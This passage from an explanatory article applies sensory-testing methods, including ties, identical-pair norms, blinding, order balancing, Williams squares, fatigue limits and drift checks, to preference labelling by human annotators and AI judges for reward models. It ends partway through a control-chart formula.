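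Asking how much better one response is adds more thresholds. An annotator has to decide where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins, and someone who sets those boundaries low will seem to have stronger preferences than a colleague who perceives the same difference. This alone may explain the firmer judgements NVIDIA received from Scale AI's annotators.

A company can also have people score each sample separately and treat equal scores as a tie. The number of ties then depends partly on the scale, because a coarse scale rounds small differences away. People who score responses out of 100 will produce far fewer ties than people who score them out of 5.

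### How people judge identical samples

Giving people two identical samples directly tests how readily they state a preference. Ennis and Collins mailed smokers pairs of identical cigarettes, and about 40% preferred one, 40% preferred the other and 20% reported no preference. Without this baseline, a company that got the same result with two different cigarettes might take the 80% who stated a preference as proof that smokers could tell them apart.

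Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that most consumers stated a preference between identical samples of potato chips, orange juice and cookies, even though they could decline to. False preferences were less common when people rated each sample, either on the usual nine-point liking scale or on a six-point scale that combined liking with intention to buy. The six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of categories, not its wording. They describe the differences as slight.

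In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) used fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar, and crisps with full and reduced salt. All three of their test designs included identical samples, and fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in each design. Some people consistently preferred the same product within one design but changed their minds in another. Lam and colleagues suggest that, for differences this small, the totals may be more useful than any one person's answers.

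People might prefer one of two identical samples for at least two reasons. One is that they assume a tasting test must contain a difference and try to be helpful by finding it. Sensory scientists call this unspoken pressure a demand characteristic, and better instructions can reduce it. The other reason is ordinary perceptual noise, which instructions can't remove. The same drink can taste slightly different from one sip to the next, so a person who says the second sip was nicer may be reporting the sensation accurately.

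### Why companies should not drop everyone who fails

Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) report in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* that dropping everyone who states a preference between two identical products tends to leave only about 20–35% of the original sample. At that rate, a company would have to recruit between 269 and 470 people to end up with the 94 in ASTM's chocolate drink example.

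The people who remain after screening with identical pairs may not be better judges, because someone who answers "no preference" to every pair passes perfectly. Lam and colleagues found that "no preference" answers came from both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't.

Xia and colleagues tried to keep more people in the sample by using unusual instructions and questions that reversed the pressure to state a preference. After screening, 80–90% of people remained. In earlier tests of crisps, milk and orange juice, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, screened out fewer people by offering some answers about buying instead of liking.

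A higher pass rate doesn't by itself show that people are judging more accurately, because the new instructions may have only made them more reluctant to choose. In the threshold model, the share of ties on identical samples rises from 20% to 85% when the threshold rises from 0.36 to about 2. At the higher threshold, people would also answer "no preference" about 75% of the time when the samples differed by a d-prime of 1, compared with 16% before. A company that changes its instructions therefore needs to test them on pairs with a known difference as well as on identical pairs.

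### Testing a result against an identicality norm

A company can keep everyone on the panel and use their answers to identical pairs as a baseline. The expected split for a product category, such as 40/20/40 for cigarettes, is called an identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) examines how to test results from a real pair against an identicality norm.

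Suppose that 200 people compare two biscuit recipes, and 98 prefer A, 30 have no preference and 72 prefer B. If biscuits had a norm of 40/20/40, two identical biscuits would be expected to produce counts of 80, 40 and 80. The usual chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

(98 − 80)²/80 + (30 − 40)²/40 + (72 − 80)²/80 = 4.05 + 2.50 + 0.80 = 7.35

With two degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.025. If the recipes were indistinguishable and the norm exactly right, a result at least this far from the norm would turn up in roughly one test in 40. The company therefore has some evidence that people respond differently to these recipes than to identical biscuits.

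Only 49% of people chose A, so the result does not show that most people prefer it. Nor does it show that 98 people have a real preference for A, because about 80 would have chosen it if the biscuits had been identical. If one person in ten truly preferred A and everyone else answered as they would for an identical pair, the expected counts would be 92, 36 and 72, which is close to what the company saw. The threshold model gives a d-prime of 0.24, which implies that people forced to choose would pick A about 57% of the time.

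About a third of the 7.35 comes from the shortage of ties rather than from either recipe's lead. An even split between the recipes can therefore also differ from the norm. Counts of 90, 20 and 90 would give a chi-square of 12.5 and a p-value of 0.002, although neither recipe is ahead. The recipes might appeal to two groups with opposite tastes, or something about the test, perhaps its wording, might have put more pressure on people to choose than when the company collected its norm.

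The calculation also treats the 40/20/40 norm as exact, but a company can only estimate a norm from a sample. Christensen and colleagues show that this test gives too many false alarms unless that sample is very large. If the biscuit norm came from another 200 people, a comparison that allowed for uncertainty in both sets of answers would give a chi-square of 3.67 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is little evidence of any difference. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests and found that two work well with samples of the usual size.

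Using a norm from cigarettes would be even worse, because the norm can vary with the product category. It is safer to give an identical pair to the same people, or to others recruited in the same way, during the same study. If the same people judge both pairs, the analyst needs a method for paired answers. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) provides one that estimates d-prime and the threshold from both pairs together.

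### Ties in preference labels

Preference labelling forms often don't offer a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) note in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most recent projects train reward models only on choices between two responses. In their own experiment, 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two people judging each pair. The annotators could decline to choose, and they answered "no preference" 20% of the time.

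The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On another 22%, one called a tie and the other chose a response, so agreement rises to 81% if a tie counts as compatible with either choice. On the remaining 19%, they chose opposite responses.

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, found an even larger share. Five annotators judged 120 pairs and called 23% of them ties. In 63% of the disagreements, one annotator chose a response and the other called a tie. When both chose a response, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

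Some of this would happen by chance. Two people who called ties 23% of the time at random, and otherwise tossed a coin, would also find ties in about 54% of their disagreements. The same calculation for Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators gives about 50%. Ties therefore account for only slightly more of the disagreement than random clicking would produce. The figures still matter to a developer that uses a forced choice, because the form misrecords mild disagreements. If one annotator prefers A and the other has no preference and clicks at random, half of these pairs will look like agreement and half like flat contradiction.

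Annotators' overall split between first and second responses also can't be compared with an identicality norm. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, with 20% ties, which looks much like the result for the mailed cigarettes. But the first response was a different text in every pair, sometimes better than the second and sometimes worse, so real preferences largely cancelled out in the total. For a meaningful comparison, an analyst has to use answers to one pair or always count votes for the same model.

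The form of the question may also change the label. The same annotators scored every response from 1 to 5 at a different time, and the preference implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie, but people reversed their preference on about 12% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two forms may measure different things. Their annotators did not repeat either form, however, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency.

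AI judges now supply many labels, and their verdicts depend heavily on the form of the question. When Casu and colleagues had six models score responses separately from 1 to 10, the two scores in a pair were equal 22–42% of the time. When the prompt asked for the better response without offering a tie, the same models returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts. The two experiments used different sets of responses, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. A dataset without ties may therefore contain many pairs that the judge would have scored as equal.

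### What to do with the ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them, but this can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 15 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 80 have no preference. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes, and the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A 55% and a gap of 0.2, which is a much better description of a group in which most people had no preference.

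Most labelling projects collect only a few judgements per pair, often just one, so discarding ties removes whole pairs from training. Those pairs would have trained the reward model to give similar responses similar scores.

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties decades ago. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, A has to beat B by a margin before the judge will choose it. Writing Δ for the gap rA − rB, η for the margin and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the probabilities are

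P(A) = σ(Δ − η), P(B) = σ(−Δ − η), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

This is almost the same idea as the threshold in Thurstone's model. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the tie a third option, whose weight depends on the average of the two scores:

P(tie) = ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) / [exp(rA) + exp(rB) + ν × exp((rA + rB)/2)]

Davidson's model extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. If A and B have scores rA and rB, the probability of choosing A is exp(rA) / [exp(rA) + exp(rB) + ν exp((rA + rB)/2)], where a larger ν means more ties. Davidson's model keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, while Rao and Kupper's does not.

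The table shows what both versions predict when the developer sets η to 0.41 and ν to 0.5, so that equal scores produce a 40/20/40 split.

| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% / 20% / 40% | 40% / 20% / 40% |
| 1 | 64% / 16% / 20% | 60% / 18% / 22% |
| 3 | 93% / 4% / 3% | 86% / 10% / 4% |

The main practical difference is that Davidson's version allows more than twice as many ties at large gaps. A developer with enough labels can check which version fits its annotators better. In both versions, a tie pulls the two scores together during training, so tied labels are still useful. But using a single η or ν treats all annotators as equally willing to call a tie, and they probably aren't. With enough labels per person, the developer can estimate a separate value for each annotator.

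A forced choice is still defensible if annotators who have no preference pick at random. But even without an instruction like NVIDIA's to favour the shorter response, an annotator may habitually break ties in favour of bullet points or a confident tone. The developer can detect this only by using pairs in which nothing important differs.

### Making identical pairs out of text

Identical pairs seem to be rare in published labelling work, perhaps because showing annotators the same response twice doesn't work well. Tasters can't tell by looking that two cups hold the same juice, but annotators can see at a glance that two responses match word for word. They then learn that the project contains checks, but not how to handle a close call.

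A pair of identical texts can reveal annotators who aren't reading. If the form allows a tie, someone who prefers one copy and writes 50 words to justify it has almost certainly not read both. In a tasting test, the same answer would be quite normal because identical drinks can taste different. Dropping someone for this answer is therefore easier to justify with text than with drinks. If the form doesn't allow ties, choosing one copy doesn't show whether the annotator read them, because they had to pick one.

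A developer needs pairs of near-identical responses to learn how annotators handle close calls. For example, one response might read "Store the bread in a paper bag at room temperature. It will keep for about three days." and the other "Keep the bread at room temperature in a paper bag. It will last about three days." The facts, tone, length and layout match. Longer responses are harder to match by hand, but a developer can generate many answers to the same prompt with one model and look for two that are close enough.

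Software alone may pick the wrong pairs. The common method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of responses. Their ratings depended mostly on meaning but also on form, and embeddings largely missed differences in length, lists and headings. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet people rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for form. A developer should also match length and layout, then ask a few people who aren't labelling for the project whether any remaining difference matters.

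Some annotators may have a real preference even between the two sentences about bread, so the tie rate on such pairs is only an approximate norm. The measured rate is also uncertain unless the sample is large. If 200 annotators judge one pair each and 20% call it a tie, the true rate could easily be from 14% to 26%. With 1,000 annotators, the range narrows to about 17.5–22.5%. Repeated judgements from a few people would narrow it less, because some people habitually call more ties than others.

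When the form offers graded answers, near-identical pairs also show how annotators use "slightly better". If they often call one of the bread responses "better" rather than "slightly better", the developer has reason to distrust a training method that gives stronger preferences more weight.

The developer can then change one irrelevant feature at a time, for example by formatting one copy of a response as bullet points and the other as a paragraph, with the same words in both. If annotators who have to choose pick the bullet points 65% of the time, the forced labels on other close pairs probably reflect the same preference. The developer then has to decide whether users share that preference or these annotators only use it to break ties. If each version appears equally often on the left and right, the developer can also use these labels to check whether annotators favour one side of the screen.

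## Hiding identity and balancing the order of samples

People can give misleading answers even to a well-worded question if they know which brand they are tasting or always taste one brand first. Food companies therefore hide what each sample is and vary the order in which people taste them. Labelling projects can do both with little extra work, although the source of a text is harder to hide than the brand of a sample.

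### Codes, booths and masking

The random three-digit codes in ASTM's chocolate drink test keep people from assuming that a cup marked A or 1 is the better one. Laboratories also use separate booths so that tasters can't see each other's reactions. *Consumption Context Effects on Fine Wine Consumer Segments' Liking and Emotions* describes a typical arrangement, in which regular Shiraz drinkers sat in individual booths and received coded glasses one at a time in random order, with water and unsalted crackers between wines.

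Seeing a label and price can change which sample people prefer. In *Half-Blind Tasting*, Goldstein poured 35 people at the University of California, Berkeley, two glasses of the same white wine from two bottles. One bottle was in a brown paper bag, and the other showed its label and a $5 price tag. Only 26% of people preferred the glass from the uncovered bottle. With a $50 wine, 59% preferred the glass from the uncovered bottle, but that group had only 18 people, too few to rule out chance.

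*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) found a similar imbalance in ratings. Thirty people tasted identical wines after seeing a price on a screen, and rated them 4.19 on average at €3 and 5.21 at €18. When they tasted the wines blind a week later, the average was 5.03. The low price therefore lowered the ratings much more than the high price raised them.

Visible features that are irrelevant to the question can also affect which sample people prefer. A juice maker comparing two recipes by taste alone can serve them under coloured light to hide which is darker. In *Making Choices While Smelling, Tasting, and Listening*, Biswas, Labrecque and colleagues (2014) gave students two paper strips with almost the same lavender scent. When the strips were the same colour, 33 of 46 students preferred the scent they smelled first. When one strip was blue and the other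 green, only 13 of 38 did.

### When style gives a model away

A labelling form can leave out the models' names, but the responses may still reveal them. Some responses mention the company that made the model, and others have recognisable features, such as a heading over every paragraph or a cheerful question at the end. Annotators who spend weeks comparing a developer's new model with its old one may well learn to tell them apart, as a brewery's staff would recognise its beer.

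Recognising the model matters if it changes the annotator's choice. An annotator who dislikes all the headings is judging the response, but one who thinks "that's the new model, so it's probably right" is judging a brand, as Goldstein's tasters did when they saw the price tag. Both may click the same button, so the developer can't tell from the labels alone which happened.

Some clues to which model wrote a response are easy to remove. The developer can delete phrases that name the model or its maker, use the same font for both responses and display both texts in full at once, since annotators might otherwise recognise a model by how fast its words appear. Removing headings and bullet points makes sense if annotators are judging accuracy, because formatting is then as irrelevant as the colour of a juice in a taste test. It is harder to justify if they are judging which response users would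 prefer, because users will see the formatting.

To check whether the blinding worked, the developer can ask annotators at the end of the project to guess which model wrote each of a few dozen responses. With two models, random guessing would be right half the time. If the annotators do much better, the developer can adapt Goldstein's method by giving the same pairs to two more groups and showing the models' names to only one. If the names hardly change the choices, recognising a model's style probably doesn't change them much either. Using responses from many models also makes guessing harder, an advantage of NVIDIA's pool of 17 models.

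### How position changes a choice

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a test of whether smell affects how people judge clothes. They asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The smell had no effect, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Annotators' written justifications are therefore unlikely to reveal position bias, a tendency to choose a sample because of where or when it appears.

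Tasters can also favour the first sample. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, told 142 people that they would taste different local wines made from one kind of grape. Each person got between two and five glasses of the same wine, then named a favourite. Of the 32 people who had two glasses, about 70% chose the first. In longer sequences, people also chose the first glass more often than the second or third, but with four or five glasses the last was popular too, mainly among people who knew a lot about wine.

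Mantonakis and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that tasters compare each new wine with their favourite so far, and that the new wine wins only 30% of the time. With four identical glasses, the first must win three comparisons to be chosen, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. The last must win only one, so it is chosen 30% of the time. The second and third are chosen 15% and 21% of the time. People who know less about wine may stop comparing carefully partway through, which would remove the advantage of coming last.

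*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) also reports that people at real whisky tastings, which have long sequences, most often favoured the final sample, even after accounting for the whiskies' age and the tendency of stronger ones to come later.

Even with only two samples, the favoured position can depend on how similar they are. When Biswas and colleagues gave restaurant customers two lemonades of slightly different strength, 76% preferred the first. When the drinks were lemonade and strawberry-watermelon, 70% preferred the second. Chocolates showed almost the same reversal. The groups were small, and several of the preferences for the second sample narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold, but the pattern recurred across drinks, chocolates and scents.

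Biswas and colleagues suggest that people get used to a repeated sensation, which puts the second of two similar samples at a disadvantage. When the samples differ, this matters less, and people favour the second because their memory of the first has faded. Consistent with this explanation, students who smelled coffee beans between two similar scents tended to prefer the second.

This explanation probably doesn't apply to text, which annotators can reread. Biswas and colleagues also found that only sensory similarity affected which position people preferred. Telling people whether two drinks came from the same brand had no such effect.

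Responses shown side by side are more like items on a menu or shelf, where the favoured position also varies. The review *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* reports an advantage for the first name on a voting ballot, the middle bottle on a supermarket shelf, and dishes at either end of a menu. The order of answer options can also matter. Castura (2009), in *Do panellists donkey vote in sensory Choose-All-That-Apply questions?*, found that people ticked a word describing appearance 5.9 percentage points more often when it came first on the form. A labelling form that asks annotators to tick reasons for their choice should therefore vary the order of the reasons.

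### What balancing does to a result

Since nobody can reliably predict which position people will favour, companies give half the tasters A first and the other half B first. Suppose A's score in the Bradley–Terry model is 0.4 higher than B's and coming first adds 0.3 to either sample's score, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being chosen). When A comes first, the gap is 0.7 and A wins 66.8% of the time. When A comes second, the gap is 0.1 and A wins 52.5% of the time. The average is 59.7%, close to the 59.9% A would get without position bias.

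If A always came first, the company would report that A won 66.8% of the time. Even if the samples were equally good, A would win 57.4% of the time, and with a large enough test the company would name it the favourite. A developer that always shows its new model's response on the left runs the same risk.

The average of A's win rates in the two orders is less accurate when position matters more. If A's true score is 1 higher than B's and coming first adds 2 to either sample's score, A wins 95% of the time when first and 27% when second. The average is 61%, although A would win 73% of the time without position bias. It still correctly favors A, but it corresponds to a score gap of only 0.45, less than half the true gap.

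An analyst can avoid this by adding position to the Bradley–Terry model, as Davidson and Beaver did in 1977. In one common form, the model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + b × o)))

where o is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The order term b is positive when people favour the first sample and negative when they favour the second. In the original example, A's log-odds of winning are 0.7 when first and 0.1 when second. Half their sum gives the true gap, 0.4, and half their difference gives b, 0.3.

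If the company had always served A first, it would know only that the two effects add up to 0.7. A could be better by 0.7 with no position bias, or only as good as B with a bias of 0.7. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing at least some pairs in both orders solves this problem. A circle of comparisons also works. If A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another and C before A in a third, the true score differences cancel when the analyst adds the three log-odds, leaving 3b.

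Most labelling projects collect too few judgements on each pair to show its two responses equally often in each order. Three annotators can't be divided evenly between the two orders, as ASTM's 96 consumers can, with 48 for each. Choosing the sides at random still prevents position from systematically favouring one kind of response across the dataset. The developer can also estimate b while training the reward model and leave it out when scoring new responses.

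### What a mean near zero can hide

HelpSteer3-Preference records each preference on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The mean across the dataset is −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of low position bias. If the order of the responses was random, the mean does show little bias on average, but individual annotators could still have been biased.

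Biases in different parts of a dataset can cancel out. Here, the mean for programming tasks is −0.128, which leans towards response 1, while the means for the other three parts lean towards response 2 by between 0.023 and 0.042, and the overall mean is almost exactly zero. The lean in the programming tasks is small, equivalent to changing about one label in 31 from "response 2 is better" to "response 1 is better". But it is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that such a lean could come from the annotators or from a stronger model appearing more often in one position.

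Opposite habits in different annotators could cancel out in the same way. Suppose half the annotators favour the first response by 1 in log-odds and the other half favour the second by 1. If the responses are equally good, one group picks the first 73% of the time and the other 27%, so the overall split is even. If one response is better by 1, annotators with no position bias would choose it 73% of the time. The biased annotators choose it 88% of the time when it is in their favoured position and 50% when it isn't, an average of 69%. Their labels are therefore less accurate, even though the average position bias is zero.

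A developer can check its existing labels for position biases that differ between annotators. If the order of responses is random and nobody has a position bias, the share of first responses that each annotator chooses should vary only by chance. With 25 judgements each, the standard deviation of that share across annotators would be about 10 percentage points. If half the annotators chose the first response 73% of the time and half 27%, it would be about 25 points. This comparison works even though 25 judgements are too few to estimate any one annotator's bias well.

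The developer can measure the average position bias directly by showing the same close pairs to different annotators in opposite orders. If coming first adds 0.3 to the log-odds of being chosen, about 470 judgements would give a 90% chance of detecting the bias. This test also rules out the possibility that the better responses happened to appear more often in one position.

### Position bias in AI judges

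Developers can easily test an AI judge by giving it the same pair twice, with the order reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, which judged summaries of news articles. When the models had to choose, they changed their preferred summary on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would change the preference on 50%. None of the four is among the strongest models available in late 2026.

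In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the changes usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. This was the first summary when the article came before both, and the second when it came after them. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Among judges that assessed each criterion separately, adding a tie option and a reflection step reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. This makes the judges more consistent but doesn't show that they agree with people.

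### Carry-over and the Williams square

Carry-over is the effect of one sample on how the next is judged, unlike position bias, which depends on where a sample appears in the order. A bitter drink may make the next one seem sweeter, whether the bitter drink came first or third. Water and crackers reduce carry-over, and companies arrange the order of samples so that any remaining effect doesn't consistently help or harm one product.

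Simply rotating four samples isn't enough. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, every sample appears once in each position, but B follows A three times and never follows C or D. If A is bitter, its aftertaste affects B far more often than the others. The statistician E. J. Williams published a better arrangement in 1949:

| Taster | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
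| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every sample still appears once in each position, but now it also immediately follows every other sample once. The neighbouring pairs are AB, BD and DC in the first row, BC, CA and AD in the second, CD, DB and BA in the third, and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. These are all 12 possible ordered pairs. To make each new row, the analyst moves every letter in the row above one step through the alphabet, with D becoming A.

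This works because each step from one sample to the next in the first row has a different length. A to B is one step through the alphabet, B to D is two, and D to C is three, counting A as the letter after D. With an odd number of samples, the method generally needs two squares, so five samples require ten orders.

MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989), in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, showed how to use Williams's designs in hall tests, in which consumers try several products in a hired venue. With 96 consumers and four products, 24 people would taste the products in each of four orders. The designs balance carry-over only from the sample immediately before, so an aftertaste that lasts beyond the next sample could still affect the results.

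Balancing can also fail if sample A affects B more than B affects A. Suppose A is better than B by 0.4, and A's aftertaste makes B worse by another 0.6, while B has no effect on A. A wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 66%, although A would win only 60% if people tasted each drink with a clean palate. Adding an order term doesn't help, because a true gap of 0.7 and a position bias of 0.3 would produce the same results. The same could happen with text if one response explains a difficult idea so well that the next seems redundant, but the reverse order has no such effect.

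### Carry-over between labelling tasks

Labels can also depend on the previous item. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied language datasets from before developers collected preference labels on a large scale. In one task, crowdworkers read two sentences and said which of the events they described had happened first. Among workers who didn't always give the same answer, the odds of giving an answer were about 40% lower if they had given it on the previous item. That could lower a 50% chance to about 37%. These workers may have expected the answers to alternate, as some gamblers expect red after a run of black.

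When crowdworkers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the effect went the other way. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that these effects don't all push a score in the same direction.

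Williams squares are useful when several people compare the same few responses to one prompt. With thousands of different pairs, random orders are simpler. A good or bad previous pair probably affects ratings of each response more than preferences between them, since it may shift an annotator's judgment of both new responses in the same direction. But annotators who have just chosen the left response several times may start to expect the right one to be better.

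The developer should choose at random which model's response appears on the left for each pair, instead of alternating sides. If the stronger model's response switched sides with every pair, annotators who alternated their answers could seem to recognise quality.

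## Limiting fatigue in a session and drift over weeks

Varying the order of samples keeps fatigue from affecting one product's results more than another's, but it doesn't make tired people judge any better. Sensory panels therefore also limit how much each person judges at one sitting, and panel leaders check whether assessors still apply the same standards weeks later. Most session limits protect the tongue and nose, so they are little use to a labelling project, but the checks on standards transfer much more easily.

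### Adaptation, fatigue and boredom

In sensory adaptation, the nose responds less and less to a constant smell and recovers in clean air, which is why people who walk into a bakery stop noticing the smell within minutes. Mental fatigue is a loss of attention after long concentration, whereas bored people could still concentrate but have stopped trying. ASTM (2021), in a guide to evaluating odours, lists adaptation and mental fatigue separately and suggests breaks and neutral air. Neutral air helps with adaptation but not with mental fatigue.

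Of the three, only fatigue and boredom affect annotators. Even with smells, adaptation can matter less than people expect. *Sensory Testing*, an article in the Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists, describes a panel of about 30 people who took the same 12-jar smelling test four times in a row. The share who could tell the samples apart was 52%, 58%, 50% and 50%. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest decline, but smelling 48 jars clearly did not exhaust the panelists' sense of smell. *Sensory Testing* gives a lower limit for tasting, usually the three samples of a triangle test, because one taste lingers into the next.

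The article also reports that feedback is an effective way to relieve boredom. Its panel members enjoy the test and eagerly ask whether they got it right, and the organisers can tell them. A preference test has no right answer, but a developer could still tell annotators whether they spotted a planted factual error. The developer shouldn't give feedback on matters of taste, because annotators would learn to reproduce the developer's preferences.

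### How many samples people judge in a session

Limits vary with how long a flavour lingers. The table draws on the textbook *Sensory Evaluation Techniques*, by Meilgaard, Civille and Carr, the official olive oil tasting method, and guidance from the European flavour industry's association, EFFA (2025).

| What people judge | Samples per session | Where the limit comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biscuits | 8–10 | Textbook |
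| One food with different flavourings | Up to 8, depending on complexity | EFFA |
| Beer | 6–8 | Textbook |
| Olive oil | Up to 4, in at most three sessions a day | Official method |
| Spicy, smoked, bitter or greasy food | 1–2 | Textbook |
| Appearance only | 20–30 | Textbook |

These are mostly rules of thumb from long practice. The 48-jar test is an experiment, but it shows only that one panel could manage 48 mild smells, so it doesn't establish a limit for strong perfumes.

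The rules for preparing tasters also owe a lot to custom. EFFA tells assessors not to eat, drink or smoke for 30 minutes beforehand, while clinical tests of taste and smell commonly require an hour without food or drink. Fjaeldstad and Fernandes (2020), in *Chemosensory Sensitivity after Coffee Consumption Is Not Static*, write that the scientific basis for the hour is unclear. EFFA also requires every assessor to follow the same rinsing procedure, and olive oil tasters chew a slice of apple, rinse with water and wait at least 15 minutes between sessions. In *The Coffee Bean Meme* (2011), a post on the blog First Nerve, a smell scientist doubts that such cleansing works and cites a study in which neither bread nor water made any difference. Even if cleansing doesn't help, a fixed routine keeps the procedure the same for all samples.

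Perfume shops often put out jars of coffee beans for customers to sniff between scents. In 2011 the psychologist Alexis Grosofsky and her colleagues at Beloit College tested whether this helps, using 63 students. Each student smelled and rated three perfumes, sniffed coffee beans, lemon slices or plain air, and then tried to pick out the new perfume from a set of four. According to First Nerve, 57% succeeded after plain air, 62% after coffee and 86% after lemon, and the differences were not statistically significant.

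Those percentages match 12, 13 and 18 correct answers in three groups of 21, which would give a p-value of about 0.10. Only one more student answered correctly with coffee than with plain air. With groups this small, coffee could have raised the success rate by as much as 30 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 25, so the test gives shops no reason to offer coffee beans but doesn't prove them useless. Mutamayez Perfume's *Influence of Smelling Coffee on Olfactory Habituation* (2018), a page on a perfume seller's website, describes an experiment from Noam Sobel's laboratory in which perfumes seemed as strong as before after people smelled coffee, but weaker after they smelled plain air. That experiment measured perceived strength and Grosofsky's measured recognition, so both results could be right.

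Some laboratories begin with a warm-up sample and discard its score, because people need to try at least one product before they settle on how to use the scale. In difference tests, tasters may also alternate between the two products beforehand to learn how they differ. Michael O'Mahony and colleagues reported in 1988 that this made people better at telling the products apart. A labelling project can likewise start each session with a few pairs that it leaves out of the training data.

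The textbook's limit for judging appearance is the closest to one for a reading task, because mental fatigue sets it. But at about four minutes' reading per pair, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, 25 pairs would take 100 minutes, not counting time spent looking things up or writing. A sensible limit for text would count minutes or words rather than pairs. A developer has to find that limit by checking whether its own annotators' results on known pairs get worse during a session.

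### How panel leaders detect drift

Drift is a gradual change in how a judge or panel applies the same criteria. An assessor who scores bitterness every week may slowly start giving a 5 to samples they would once have given a 4. Panels guard against this by using reference standards, such as the 2% sugar solution, even after training ends. *Inter laboratory validation of newly formulated reference* (2025), a paper on olive oil, explains that references with known values help assessors memorise each intensity and let panels monitor themselves over time. In a recalibration session, assessors taste the references again and discuss any scores that have moved.

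Assessors take more care when they know they are tasting a reference, so panel leaders also hide controls among the ordinary samples. The International Olive Council's *Internal Quality Control Guidelines* (2026) recommend checking the panel with reference materials and with samples it has already analysed. As a guideline, these checks should make up at least 9% of all samples. *Panel leader*, part of the UK's olive oil rules, requires leaders to show at all times that their tasters are under control and recommends periodic calibration.

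ISO 11132 provides statistics for checking whether assessors on a descriptive panel can tell products apart (discrimination), give the same product the same score again (repeatability) and agree with one another. An assessor needs to do all three. Suppose a panel's average sweetness scores for three jams are 3, 5 and 7. An assessor who gives every jam a 5, every time, has perfect repeatability but no discrimination. An assessor who always scores them 7, 5 and 3 discriminates and repeats perfectly but disagrees with the rest of the panel, perhaps because they misunderstood which end of the scale means sweet.

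All three statistics can look good while the whole panel drifts. If every assessor starts scoring one point higher, they still distinguish the jams, repeat their scores within the session and agree with one another. Only a reference with a known value will reveal the change. The ISO standard excludes comparisons of the same panel at different times, so a panel leader who uses it to check for drift has to add references and track the scores the references receive from session to session.

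The same can happen in a labelling project if a supplier tells all its annotators to be stricter about long answers. Their labels may change even though they agree with each other as much as before, or more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Recalibration makes sense for annotators who judge against guidelines. Ordinary users who report their own taste have no standard to return to, so a change in their choices on a reference pair gives the developer information about users.

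### A control chart for preference labels

Factories use control charts to decide whether a change in a measurement is more than chance. A developer can make one from a reference pair, which is a pair of responses whose usual split is already known. Suppose 85% of trained annotators have chosen response A in the past, and the project now collects 40 judgements of the pair each week. The conventional lower limit is three standard errors below the expected rate:

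lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

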